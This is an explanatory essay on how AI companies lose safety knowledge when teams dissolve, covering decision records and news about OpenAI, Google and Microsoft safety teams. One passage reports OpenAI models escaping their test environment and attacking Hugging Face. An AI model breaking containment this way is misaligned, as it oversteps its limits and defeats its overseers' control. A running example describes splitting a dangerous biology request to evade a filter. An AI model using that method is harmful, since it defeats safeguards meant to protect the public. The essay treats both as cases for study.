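# Preserving Safety Warnings and Design Rationale When AI Teams Dissolve or Staff Depart

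## What a safety team knows and how a company loses it

Organisational memory is the knowledge gained by an organisation's people that the organisation can still find and use. At a company that develops AI models, part of that memory concerns safety, including why a safeguard exists, which test results to trust, who warned against a decision and how the company responded. A few specialists hold much of this knowledge. AI companies have broken up several teams of such specialists, and others leave one at a time for ordinary reasons. The safeguards remain in use, and whoever inherits them has to decide what to change, often without knowing why they were set up that way.

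### What the team does and knows

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one such team at the company. Its members write the rules on permitted use, advise the people who train the model, test each new model before release, filter live traffic, and look for patterns of abuse afterwards. When they tested a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, they concluded that it could help spammers, and before launch they built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspect accounts.

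AI companies publish some of this work in system cards and safety frameworks. A system card is the safety report released with a new model. A safety framework is the company's rules for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results. Neither is written for the engineer who must maintain a particular filter a year later.

Suppose a company's chatbot has a filter that scores each request from 0 to 1 for how likely it is that the user wants help with a biological weapon, and blocks everything above a threshold. The obvious threshold is 0.5, but an engineer on the safety team chooses 0.3 because she has spent an afternoon splitting one dangerous request into six ordinary-looking laboratory questions. Each scored between 0.35 and 0.45, so a threshold of 0.5 would let all six through. She changes the number in the code, tells a colleague why over lunch, and moves on to her next task.

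A year later, the company has dissolved the team, the engineer works elsewhere, and the colleague has forgotten the conversation. Biology students are complaining about refused homework questions. A product team tests the filter at 0.5 on the company's standard set of 1,000 dangerous requests, finds that it catches 985, down from 990, and makes the change. Nobody on the product team has been careless, since they tested the fix before adopting it and the test came out well.

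They lacked a judgement about how much the test could show. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works out how much a failed attack is worth as evidence. Let q₁ be the chance that a test draws harmful behaviour from an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it does so from a safe one. By Bayes' rule, a test that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the system is safe by (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁). If both chances are 0.9, the ratio is 1 and the clean result carries no information, however aggressive the attack looked. The ratio is also 1 for the product team's test, because the standard set contains no split requests and so has zero chance of exposing that weakness, whether or not it exists.

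The same paper recommends using a positive control, a model that testers already know has the dangerous capability, to check whether a test can detect it. The engineer's six questions could have served a similar purpose, since a test that passes the 0.5 setting while all six go through cannot detect the problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, results also vary with the red team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available. An old evaluation score is therefore hard to interpret without the people who produced it or a good account of their methods.

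The reason for the 0.3 is design rationale, which means the reasons for a design decision, along with the options rejected and the assumptions made. If the engineer had also written to her manager that the standard set needed split requests, and had heard nothing back, her message would be an open warning, a recorded concern that nobody with authority has yet answered. When a company dissolves a team, the person who raised an open warning and the person responsible for answering it may both leave or move to other work.

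Loosening a filter can be sound. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company deliberately launched its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then later narrowed the filter. In the company's own testing, the change cut the number of biology queries diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Staff rewrote the filter's rules, took comments from experts inside and outside the company, retrained the filter and checked that it still caught harmful requests. They knew that the original setting included a safety margin and why. The invented product team also wanted to help its users, but did not know there was a margin.

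### Where the memory sits

The standard account of organisational memory is a 1991 article by the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson. More than 300 articles had cited it by 2010, according to *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?* (Anderson and Sun, 2010). Walsh and Ungson defined organisational memory as stored information from an organisation's past that "can be brought to bear on present decisions". The second condition is harder to meet than the first, since a forgotten file in a basement is stored but can't inform a decision.

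They also named five places, or "bins", where an organisation holds this information. *How do organizations remember?* (Fiedler and Welpe, 2010) lists them as individuals, culture, transformations (the logic by which work gets done, including routines), structures and ecology (the physical workplace). The invented company used all five. The engineer and her colleague remembered the reason. Their team had a habit of distrusting clean results. A routine required every filter change to pass the standard set. The structure gave one team responsibility for the filter, and the two colleagues sat close enough to have lunch together. Dissolving the team emptied every bin except the one holding the routine, which then misled the product team.

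The number in the code also survived. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Technology Is Not Enough* points out that a company can build a lesson into its work processes or a product's architecture so that employees don't have to remember it. But this also separates the lesson from its reason. The 0.3 was still in force after everyone who understood it had left or forgotten the reason, and by then it looked like a mistake.

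The five bins leave out written archives, which need their own category for a safety team because they are the part of memory that can most easily outlast the team. Fiedler and Welpe offer some evidence that writing helps. They surveyed 122 people at firms with several units in German-speaking Europe and found that codification, which means putting knowledge into stored and reusable form, accounted for the whole link between standard procedures and organisational memory. A single survey like this shows an association but cannot establish that writing caused the better memory. Fiedler and Welpe also note that few researchers had tested the theory.

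### What will not go on paper

Tacit knowledge is skill or judgement that a person has not written down, or cannot fully write down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who say such knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The two cases differ a good deal in practice. Nobody wrote down the reason for the 0.3, but one line would have been enough. The engineer's knack for guessing which attack to try next is harder to write down. It is the kind of knowledge the philosopher Michael Polanyi had in mind when he remarked that "we can know more than we can tell", which *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes.

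*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how the technique for building a new type of gas laser spread from North America to seven British laboratories. Although designs were in print, nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, and several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded learned through visits, telephone calls or transfers of staff. Part of the trouble was that laboratories with working lasers did not know which details mattered. One passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very exactly, and a laboratory that tried to do this found it impossible. Another laboratory filed its electrodes roughly from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. An engineer writing notes for a successor could make the same mistake, carefully describing details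 that don't matter and leaving out those that do.

Software is easier to pass on than a laser in one respect, because a successor can copy it exactly and run it. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026), on reproducing machine-learning research, sorts the decisions missing from a paper by what it takes to recover them. Some can be found in the code of related papers. Others can be recovered only by running the program and watching it, such as the judgement from training logs that an implementation is correct. Others are conventions that become visible only across the work of many groups. Losing this kind of knowledge sets a team back, but the team can regain it if someone suspects that it is missing.

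Writing more down does not always preserve what a team knows. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* cites research in which food-safety inspectors applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Peer review reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

### Four routes of loss

A team loses unwritten knowledge when the people who hold it leave. *Learning From Software Failures* (2025) reports interviews with ten people at a national space research centre. Six said that developers come and go frequently and take their knowledge of past failures with them. The centre relied on seniors telling juniors, which one interviewee saw as a flaw because "every six months someone will join and someone will leave". Senior engineers had no time to write down what they knew. These interviews describe how knowledge is lost, but they cannot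 establish the rate of loss.

Written records are no use if nobody can find them. The same interviewees described records of failures as scattered over several platforms, hard to locate and often overlooked. If the engineer had explained the 0.3 in a chat thread about some other bug, the company would still have the explanation, but to find it the product team would have to search for "split requests", which they have never heard of.

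A person can also find a record and not use it. The note is a year old and concerns an earlier model, the deadline is Friday, and the procedure doesn't require anyone to run the six questions again. One engineer at the space centre complained that even documented failures were seldom written up in a way readers could learn from.

The last way a company loses safety knowledge is through silence. Competition can keep people quiet. The laser scientists whom Collins interviewed would answer visitors' questions but volunteer nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about. Fear can also keep people quiet. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) draws on research showing that employees keep problems to themselves when speaking up seems risky or futile, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that members of close-knit teams censor their own doubts. In OpenAI's safety framework,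 as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company promises to document reports made to its internal safety advisory group, along with the group's decisions and reasoning. But the reviewers found that the framework's policy on raising concerns guaranteed neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation.

Writing more down might help with the other problems but make silence worse. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* argues that people may be less willing to report a failure when the record is lasting and has a name on it. An engineer who would tell a colleague over lunch that the standard test set is poor might not write that in a file that her manager, a regulator or a court could read.

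Different measures suit different routes, and they go by the following names.

| Term | Meaning | Loss it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Decision record | A short dated document stating one decision, its reasons, its owner and when to look at it again | Nobody wrote the reason down |
| Warning record | A dated document stating a safety concern, its evidence, who must answer it and what the answer was | A concern lapses without a reply |
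| Organisational change review | A check, made before a reorganisation, that every safety duty will still have a competent owner | A duty or an open warning loses its owner |
| Handover | The transfer of duties, records and know-how from a leaver to a named successor | Knowledge leaves with its holder |
| Lessons-learned system | A searchable store of past failures and advice, meant for later projects to consult | Nobody can find the record, or nobody looks |
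| Embedded assessor | An outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's | Knowledge stays inside the company, or staff are afraid to speak |

Embedded assessors are new. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI and judges them feasible and valuable, though limited in scope.

### Forgotten warnings and overruled ones

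Suppose instead that before leaving, the engineer writes to the head of product that a threshold of 0.5 would let split requests through, and attaches her six questions. The head of product reads the message, tries the questions, weighs the risk against the students' complaints and raises the threshold. The filter ends up with the same setting and the same flaw as in the first version, but this time nobody has forgotten anything.

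A warning is forgotten when the people making a decision do not have it in front of them, and for that a record in the right place is a cure. A warning is overruled when someone with authority hears it and decides against it. There a record shows who decided what, and on what grounds, and leaves the decision where it was. (The decision may even have been right. Blocking thousands of students is a real cost, and engineers can overrate a danger they discovered themselves.)

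*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a disaster of each kind. On the night of 27 January 1986, Morton Thiokol engineers argued in a teleconference with NASA against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* the next morning, because they feared that seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold. The launch went ahead, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had been documenting erosion of the seals for years, so the decision-makers would have learned little from a better archive. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, operators had long handled minor faults with informal workarounds and no systematic reporting. Safety information at the plant never reached anyone with the authority and knowledge to act on it.

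Yet when Barkett and colleagues discuss remedies, they write that in all their cases, including Three Mile Island, people raised concerns through the proper channels and lost. That is hard to square with their own account of the plant. They again blur the difference between concerns that don't reach decision-makers and concerns that don't influence them when they write that researchers' concerns at AI companies "may not reach or influence" decisions to release a model. Their evidence is a series of public resignations by researchers who said that their employers put products ahead of safety, and people who resign over a company's priorities are mostly not complaining that their concerns never reached decision-makers.

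They propose that staff document safety objections formally, that someone answer in writing, and that the objections go up a reporting line separate from the managers under pressure to ship. The first two steps improve the record, but only the separate line can give an overruled engineer a second hearing from someone else.

A company can also forget a warning it overruled. Suppose the head of product accepted the risk of split requests because the current chatbot was too weak in biology to help an attacker much. Eighteen months later, the company puts a far more capable model behind the same filter. The head of product has changed jobs, and the threshold is still 0.5. If the written answer to the engineer gave the old chatbot's weakness in biology as the reason for accepting the risk, the next owner of the filter has grounds to reopen the question.

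## What happened to AI safety teams that were broken up, 2020 to 2026

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have each broken up a team that worked on the risks of AI, or lost the people who led it. Journalists have covered these cases closely because several of those people were well known and left publicly. The coverage is good on who left and what they objected to, but it has much less on what their successors would need to know, such as why a test was designed as it was or which warnings were still unanswered.

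### Google and Microsoft

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied the social harms of machine learning. In 2020 both co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for staying, and in December the company told her it accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper did not meet the company's standard for publication. (Facebook dispersed its civic integrity team the same month.) In February 2021 Google put its research on responsible AI under a vice-president, Marian Croak. It also fired Mitchell, who had been searching her own messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said Mitchell had taken confidential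 documents out of the company. Samy Bengio, who had managed both women, resigned in April.

The paper came out in March 2021 and became very widely read, so its warning remained available to anyone at Google who wanted it. But Google lost the two people who knew the subject best, and their colleagues had a new reason to keep quiet about the next problem.

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 people in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven. Afterwards, a corporate vice-president, John Montgomery, told the team that its work would move into the product groups and that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers. He declined an employee's request to reconsider. Microsoft laid off the rest of the team in early 2023 during company-wide job cuts, the journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported that March. Microsoft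 kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules. The Ethics and Society staff had worked out what those rules meant for particular products, and former members said product teams often read the principles and could not see how to apply them.

In 2022 the team had also written a memo about Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from text. Staff had found that a prompt with an artist's name and a medium could produce images very hard to tell from the artist's own work. They proposed blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace that would offer an artist's real work to anyone who searched for the name. Employees told Schiffer and Newton that Microsoft began releasing the tool without doing either. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch because of the memo.

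These two accounts could both be true, since a company can act on a memo without adopting either of its proposals. In both, the memo reached people who could act on it, so it is a poor example of a forgotten warning. The Microsoft case is closer to lost knowledge in another respect. The written rules remained after the company lost the people who knew how to apply them, a skill that is hard to write down.

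### Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power (Salib, 2024, *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*). In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, resigned. OpenAI then dissolved the team and folded the team's work into its broader research, according to Fortune (2024).

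Leike explained his reasons publicly, writing that his team had struggled to get computing power and that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had also been disagreeing with the company's leaders about its priorities "for quite some time" (quoted in Fortune, 2025), so they knew his view and had overruled it.

Salib, a law professor writing within days of the resignations, concluded that OpenAI had probably stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. He argued that disbanding such a team ten months after founding it would be reckless even if people inside the company had honestly come to disagree about the danger. His argument is strong on priorities but weaker on what became of the work, because he assumed the effort ended with the team. Three months later, Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) included a more mixed account from Daniel Kokotajlo,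 who had worked on governance at OpenAI until April. Kokotajlo said some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects.

Kokotajlo also told Goldman that about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 at OpenAI who had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work. This is one former employee's estimate, and it covers more than the Superalignment team. Kokotajlo thought that people were "individually giving up" rather than leaving together. Those who left included John Schulman, a co-founder who had led alignment work and who went to Anthropic that August. Kokotajlo also described a chilling effect on colleagues who wanted to publish research on AGI risk.

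OpenAI next disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which developed policy ideas for the company and for society at large (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after six years because he wanted more freedom to publish. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He had already told executives and the board where he saw gaps.

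Brundage's farewell message to staff, which The Obsolete Newsletter reprints in full, is the closest any of these cases comes to a published handover. He wrote that the economic research group would move under OpenAI's new chief economist and the other staff would go to various teams. He was working with Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to Achiam's new team, Mission Alignment. He would be on the company's chat system until that Friday, would gladly meet people before he left, and would still be living nearby. The message does not list the projects or who would take over each one, though a separate document may have done so.

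Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who had studied dangerous capabilities and how to govern AI agents, left a few weeks later. She told colleagues that she could not see a place to continue that kind of work at the company.

OpenAI created Mission Alignment in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone, and the team lasted about 16 months. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and given Achiam the title of chief futurist. OpenAI described the change as routine reorganisation. By August, Achiam had left the company too. Anyone tracing a project that Brundage handed over in 2024 would therefore have to follow it through two reorganisations, and both people who arranged the first transfer have left OpenAI.

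### The Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team had the most direct responsibility for the company's safety rules. OpenAI set it up in late 2023 to test whether new models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. The team worked under OpenAI's safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework. Its first head, Aleksander Mądry, moved to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role in spring 2025 to become what he described as an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI announced neither change publicly, according to the newsletter Obsolete.

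In April 2025, a spokesperson told the newsletter that OpenAI had reorganised its safety work. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, led the Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee that made the decisions. The group's leadership would rotate every year to balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with fresh perspectives. Several teams working on capabilities, evaluations and safeguards shared the preparedness work.

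That makes OpenAI one of the few companies to have named continuity of knowledge as a reason for a safety structure. Rotation can help because each new leader has to ask why things are as they are, and after a few years several people understand the whole system instead of one. But with one-year terms, the leader who accepted a risk, like the head of product in the chatbot filter example, may have moved on before a stronger model gives reason to reconsider it.

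OpenAI published a second version of the Preparedness Framework on the same day as the newsletter's report. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, welcomed the update but objected that OpenAI had quietly dropped a promise to test versions of its models that had been further trained to be good at dangerous tasks, such as biological engineering. Testing only the ordinary model can miss abilities that appear only after extra training. OpenAI may have had good reasons for dropping the promise. A later employee who finds it in the first version but not the second would need to know those reasons before deciding whether to restore it.

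In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, left in July as the company merged safety with research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

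In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to Dent's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (2026), the company called the change streamlining. A spokesperson later told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when The Next Web published the denial.

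The two sides agree that separate people are responsible for separate risks, but disagree about whether that arrangement still amounts to a team. The Next Web found no sign that anybody had lost a job. For organisational memory, whether it counts as a team matters less than whether the people who designed the tests still run them and whether anybody still understands all the risks together. The Next Web concluded that no single team now has a view of all the risks. OpenAI could answer that Jain does, though she had been in the post for only a few weeks. Scandinaro, who had most recently overseen the full range of risks, stayed at the company but now works on AI that improves itself.

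The timing also drew attention because, weeks before the change, OpenAI had discovered that models under evaluation had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In early August, after the reported break-up, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached the threshold that the company calls critical. OpenAI has not said who made that decision. The slowdown shows that somebody could still run the tests and act on the result. But nearly everyone from the old team was probably still at OpenAI, so it is little evidence of how well the knowledge will last once they leave.

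### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company in October 2026 after three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). His team turned internal test results, risk judgements and release decisions into system cards that outsiders could understand. He was also the main drafter of the second version of the Preparedness Framework, according to 程's report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, *OpenAI安全团队持续地震！负责人离职，三名员工因泄密被开* (2026). That report also covers the dismissal of three employees over leaks. When it appeared, OpenAI had not named a successor to Robinson.

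Robinson explained why he quit in an essay for The Atlantic. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach that becomes more dangerous as AI grows more capable. *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that his example was OpenAI's failure to stop its models going rogue during testing. He praised his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but he thought that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He argued that AI companies should copy nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security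 in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models.

Robinson's complaint is about pace and culture, and he says new rules alone would not be enough. Nothing in the published extracts suggests that OpenAI was losing knowledge. But his departure removes someone who knew an unusually wide range of the work, because writing a safety report means asking every testing team what it found and deciding how much of it the evidence supports. A system card records the conclusions, but the doubts he heard and left out, and the wording he rejected as too confident, may exist only in drafts and in his memory.

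The second version of the framework presents the same difficulty. Candela, who OpenAI says was closely involved in preparing it, moved to other work before it came out. Robinson drafted much of it and has now left. If a new employee wants to know why OpenAI dropped the promise that Adler found missing, two of the obvious people to ask are no longer in safety roles at the company. Other members of the drafting group may well remember, and OpenAI may have good notes.

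### Among the product teams or in a team of their own

Microsoft and OpenAI both moved safety work closer to the people who build products and models. The Next Web, though critical of OpenAI, sets out a reasonable case for doing this. The people who write assessments in a central team are often not the ones who know the model best. Warnings can also stall in a central team, because everybody else can treat a concern as dealt with once the safety team has it. If a specialist in biological risk sits with the engineers who train the model, the specialist's analysis can influence the design while it is still easy to change. Many security departments have reorganised in this way and regard it as an improvement.

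The argument also applies to institutional memory. If the engineer who set the chatbot filter's threshold had worked on the product team, she would probably have explained it to the people who later wanted to change it. They might have forgotten too, but with more people told, it is more likely that someone would have remembered.

Spreading safety staff across product groups has its own drawbacks, because some of their knowledge applies to more than one product. A method for bringing out abilities that a model doesn't normally show may have been developed to test biology skills but work just as well for testing hacking skills. Colleagues on one team share such methods informally, but once they work in different parts of the company, somebody has to arrange for them to talk. Product groups also reorganise often, and a lone safety specialist may have nobody nearby who could take over the work.

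Specialists may also find it harder to delay a launch if they report to the manager responsible for it. The Next Web points out that under the old arrangement, regulators, reporters and staff could all identify the team that was supposed to raise the alarm. OpenAI's present structure is a compromise. The company says that the leaders for each risk report to a head of safety rather than a product manager, but that the safety and research organisations both come under Glaese, one level higher.

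Neither arrangement is plainly better for preserving knowledge. Specialists spread among product teams are well placed to remember why a particular safeguard exists, while a central team is better at keeping shared methods and noticing when two groups have the same problem. A company can do both by placing specialists with the engineers and keeping a small central group for methods, records and unanswered warnings. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group could be that central group. Switching often between arrangements is harder to defend, because each change breaks up the contacts that made the previous one work. OpenAI said in April 2025 that preparedness work was spread across several teams. It hired a new head of Preparedness in February 2026, and by August it had again divided the work by subject.

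### How much of the loss was knowledge

The cases in the following table look more alike in the middle columns than in the outer ones. Nearly every company reassigned the work, at least officially.

| Team and date | People affected | Company's stated reason | Where the work went | Known losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Ethical AI, December 2020 to April 2021 | Both leaders and their manager left; the team continued | Gebru had resigned; Mitchell had broken security rules | Stayed in research under a new vice-president | Leaders; confidence that staff could publish criticism |
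| Microsoft, Ethics and Society, October 2022 to March 2023 | About 30 in 2020, then about seven, then none | Responsibility was moving into product groups | Product groups; a separate office kept the rules | Staff who knew how to apply the rules to a product |
| OpenAI, Superalignment, May 2024 | Both leaders left; others moved | The work would join broader research | Other research teams | Leaders; a protected claim on computing power |
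| OpenAI, AGI Readiness, October 2024 | The leader left; others moved or left later | None in the leader's message to staff | Chief economist, Mission Alignment and other teams | The leader; a place for some policy research |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment, February 2026 | Seven moved | Routine reorganisation | Other teams | The team; its leader left within months |
| OpenAI, Preparedness, July 2026 (OpenAI denies disbanding it) | The head moved; no reported job losses | Streamlining | A leader for each risk, under the head of safety | A single team covering every risk |

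Most of the losses in the last column concern people, independence or priority. Leike wanted computing power, Brundage wanted freedom to publish, Robinson wanted the company to take more care, and the Microsoft employees wanted executives to take their advice. These complaints are about how a company used what its staff knew, and they would make sense even if it had preserved all of that knowledge.

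None of the accounts of these six teams contains direct evidence of lost knowledge, such as an engineer weakening a safeguard without knowing what it was for, or a new team spending months rediscovering a flaw its predecessors had already found. The Microsoft case comes closest. Former members described a skill that they expected the company to miss, but nobody traced a later mistake to its absence.

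The lack of news reports about lost knowledge is very weak evidence that none was lost. Outsiders would rarely hear about such a loss, because the people who stay may not realise that anything is missing, and the people who leave are no longer there to see any mistakes that result. A news report is therefore unlikely whether or not a company has lost important knowledge.

According to the Obsolete Newsletter, 29 authors of four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 were at OpenAI when the papers appeared, and only five were still there in October 2024, although the count may include some people twice. Five years is a very long time at a start-up, as the newsletter notes, but anyone with a question about the reasoning behind those papers would by then have had few people left to ask inside the company.

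A former OpenAI employee wrote to Obsolete in 2025 that information about safety procedures was so divided up that it was never clear "what we had promised, if we had done it", or who was responsible. This is evidence of poor organisational memory, but it comes from one anonymous person. It also describes the company during that person's time there, so some of the trouble may have existed before the teams were broken up.

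The most useful research on the question is *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), for which Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed people whose job was to bring ethics into product development at technology companies. The study found three common obstacles: companies cared most about launching products, ethical concerns were hard to express in the numbers by which companies judge success, and frequent reorganisations cut ethics workers off from the knowledge and relationships they needed. These workers usually have to persuade product teams because they cannot give them orders, so they need to know whom to ask and to have that person's trust. A reorganisation can deprive them of both even if nobody leaves the company.

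This supports a mechanism only implied by the news reports, and it suggests that a company may lose some of what a team knew even if it moves every member to a new job, as OpenAI did with Mission Alignment. The interviews cannot show how much is lost, because Ali and colleagues had no comparison group of companies that reorganised less often and relied on ethics workers' own accounts of why their work was difficult. Pressure to launch may have caused some of the trouble that the workers attributed to reorganisation.

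## Recording the reasons for a design when the decision is made

When a company reorganises or safety staff leave, it loses less if the people who chose its safeguards wrote down their reasons while they still remembered them. Planners, architects and software engineers have tried to keep such records since about 1970. They have developed several workable formats but have had much less success getting busy people to fill them in.

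### Recording the argument

*Making Argumentation Serve Design* (Fischer, Lemke and colleagues, 1991) credits the design theorist Horst Rittel with first arguing that designers should record their reasons. Rittel's notation, the issue-based information system (IBIS), began in urban planning, building design and government policy. In IBIS, an issue is a question the designers have to settle, a position is a possible answer, and an argument supports or opposes a position. Any of the three can raise a further issue, so the record grows into a network.

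For the chatbot filter in the earlier example, the first issue would be the score at which the filter should block a request. One position is 0.5. An argument for it is that the filter would refuse fewer homework questions, and an argument against it is that the engineer's six split questions would get through. Another position is 0.3, which would stop all six but annoy more students. If somebody then asks why the standard test set did not reveal the problem, that question becomes a new issue with its own positions.

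The notation preserves rejected arguments, which are usually the first thing people forget, but it also produces a lot of paper. A lively discussion could easily generate more issues and links between them than people could track by hand, and by the late 1980s software engineers were building computer tools to manage them.

In 1991, MacLean and colleagues described a more compact method called questions, options and criteria (QOC). The designers write down a question, the options and the criteria for a good answer, then mark whether each option does well or badly on each criterion. The original diagrams use a solid line when an option meets a criterion and a dotted line when it does not. A grid can hold the same information. Here the question is how the filter should treat requests that look harmless one at a time.

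| Option | Stops the six split questions | Lets homework through | Ready before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block above 0.5 | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Block above 0.3 | Yes | Less often | Yes |
| Score whole conversations | Probably | Mostly | No |

A successor can see at once from the grid that the third option lost only because of the launch date, and so deserves another look now that the launch is over. But a "Yes" in the grid doesn't show how anyone reached that answer.

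### A complete decision record

Michael Nygard's Cognitect post *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011) describes the short decision record that software teams use. Nygard considers a newcomer who finds a puzzling decision with no explanation. The newcomer can accept it blindly, which makes the team afraid to change anything if it happens often enough, or reverse it blindly, as the product team did with the 0.3.

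He proposes writing one or two pages on each decision, in full sentences, "as if it is a conversation with a future developer". Each record has a title, context, decision, status and consequences, including the unwelcome ones. The team stores the records with the code, numbers them and never reuses a number. If it later reverses a decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded.

Nygard's template has no separate section for rejected options, evidence, an owner or an event that should reopen the question. A safety team needs all four, because the next person to change the filter may be on another team and under pressure to loosen it. The engineer's record could look like this.

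| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Record 14: Block biology requests that score above 0.3 |
| Date and status | 12 May 2025. Accepted. |
| Context | The filter scores each request separately, so a user can split a dangerous request into questions that look like ordinary laboratory work. Many of our users are biology students. |
| Decision | The filter blocks any request that scores above 0.3. |
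| Rejected options | *Block above 0.5:* lets all six split questions through. *Score whole conversations:* probably better, but needs three months of work and we launch in two weeks. |
| Evidence | Six questions from one split request scored between 0.35 and 0.45. On the standard set of 1,000 dangerous requests, 0.5 catches 985 and 0.3 catches 990. That set contains no split requests, so it cannot show whether a threshold stops them. The six questions are in the restricted test store. |
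| Assumptions | Other split requests will score about the same as these six. This rests on one person's work in one afternoon. The 0.05 below the lowest score is a guess at a safe margin. Answers to the six questions would help an attacker; no biologist has checked this. |
| Consequences | The filter will refuse some homework questions, and students will complain. |
| Owner | Head of biology safeguards. If that post disappears, the head of safety names a new owner. |
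| Reopen when | Someone proposes a different threshold, retrains the filter, puts a new model behind it or makes it able to score whole conversations. Otherwise, 12 November 2025. Run the six questions before raising the threshold. |

With this record, the product team would have known that its clean result on the standard set meant very little. It might still have raised the threshold, since the entry on assumptions gave it fair grounds to ask a biologist whether the six answers were dangerous at all. An engineer who wanted only to defend her threshold would have left that entry out.

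The six questions stay out of the record because many employees can open it and the questions show how to get past the filter. Fowler, in *Architecture Decision Record*, recommends linking to supporting material anyway, to keep the record to about a page. The engineer should also put the record's number in a comment beside the 0.3 in the code, because anyone changing the threshold will open that file but may not think to search for a record.

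### How well records have worked

Conklin and Yakemovic (1991), in *A Process-Oriented Approach to Design Rationale*, report on the use of Rittel's notation in a software project at the computer company NCR. Their approach records the argument during the discussion instead of reconstructing it later. The designers still remember the rejected options at that point, but they have to change how they work, because somebody must sort the conversation into issues, positions and arguments as it happens.

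A record also has to be useful to someone who was not there when the decision was made. Karsenty (1996), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Design Rationale Documents*, gave designers who were reusing an earlier mechanical design a set of documents describing the solution and the reasons for it. Sutcliffe and Ryan report, in *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale*, that the designers could find answers to 41% of their questions in these documents. (Accounts of the study differ on whether this means all their questions or only those about reasons.) The documents helped explain why the earlier designers had made a choice and what else they could have chosen, but did not cover many questions about how the device worked or the properties of its interfaces.

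41% is a lot for people who would otherwise have had to guess, but it also means that even careful records of reasons leave many of a successor's questions unanswered. Record 14 gives the reason for the 0.3 threshold, but someone who has to retrain the filter must also know how it computes a score. To learn that, she needs the code, its documentation and preferably a conversation with the last person who retrained it.

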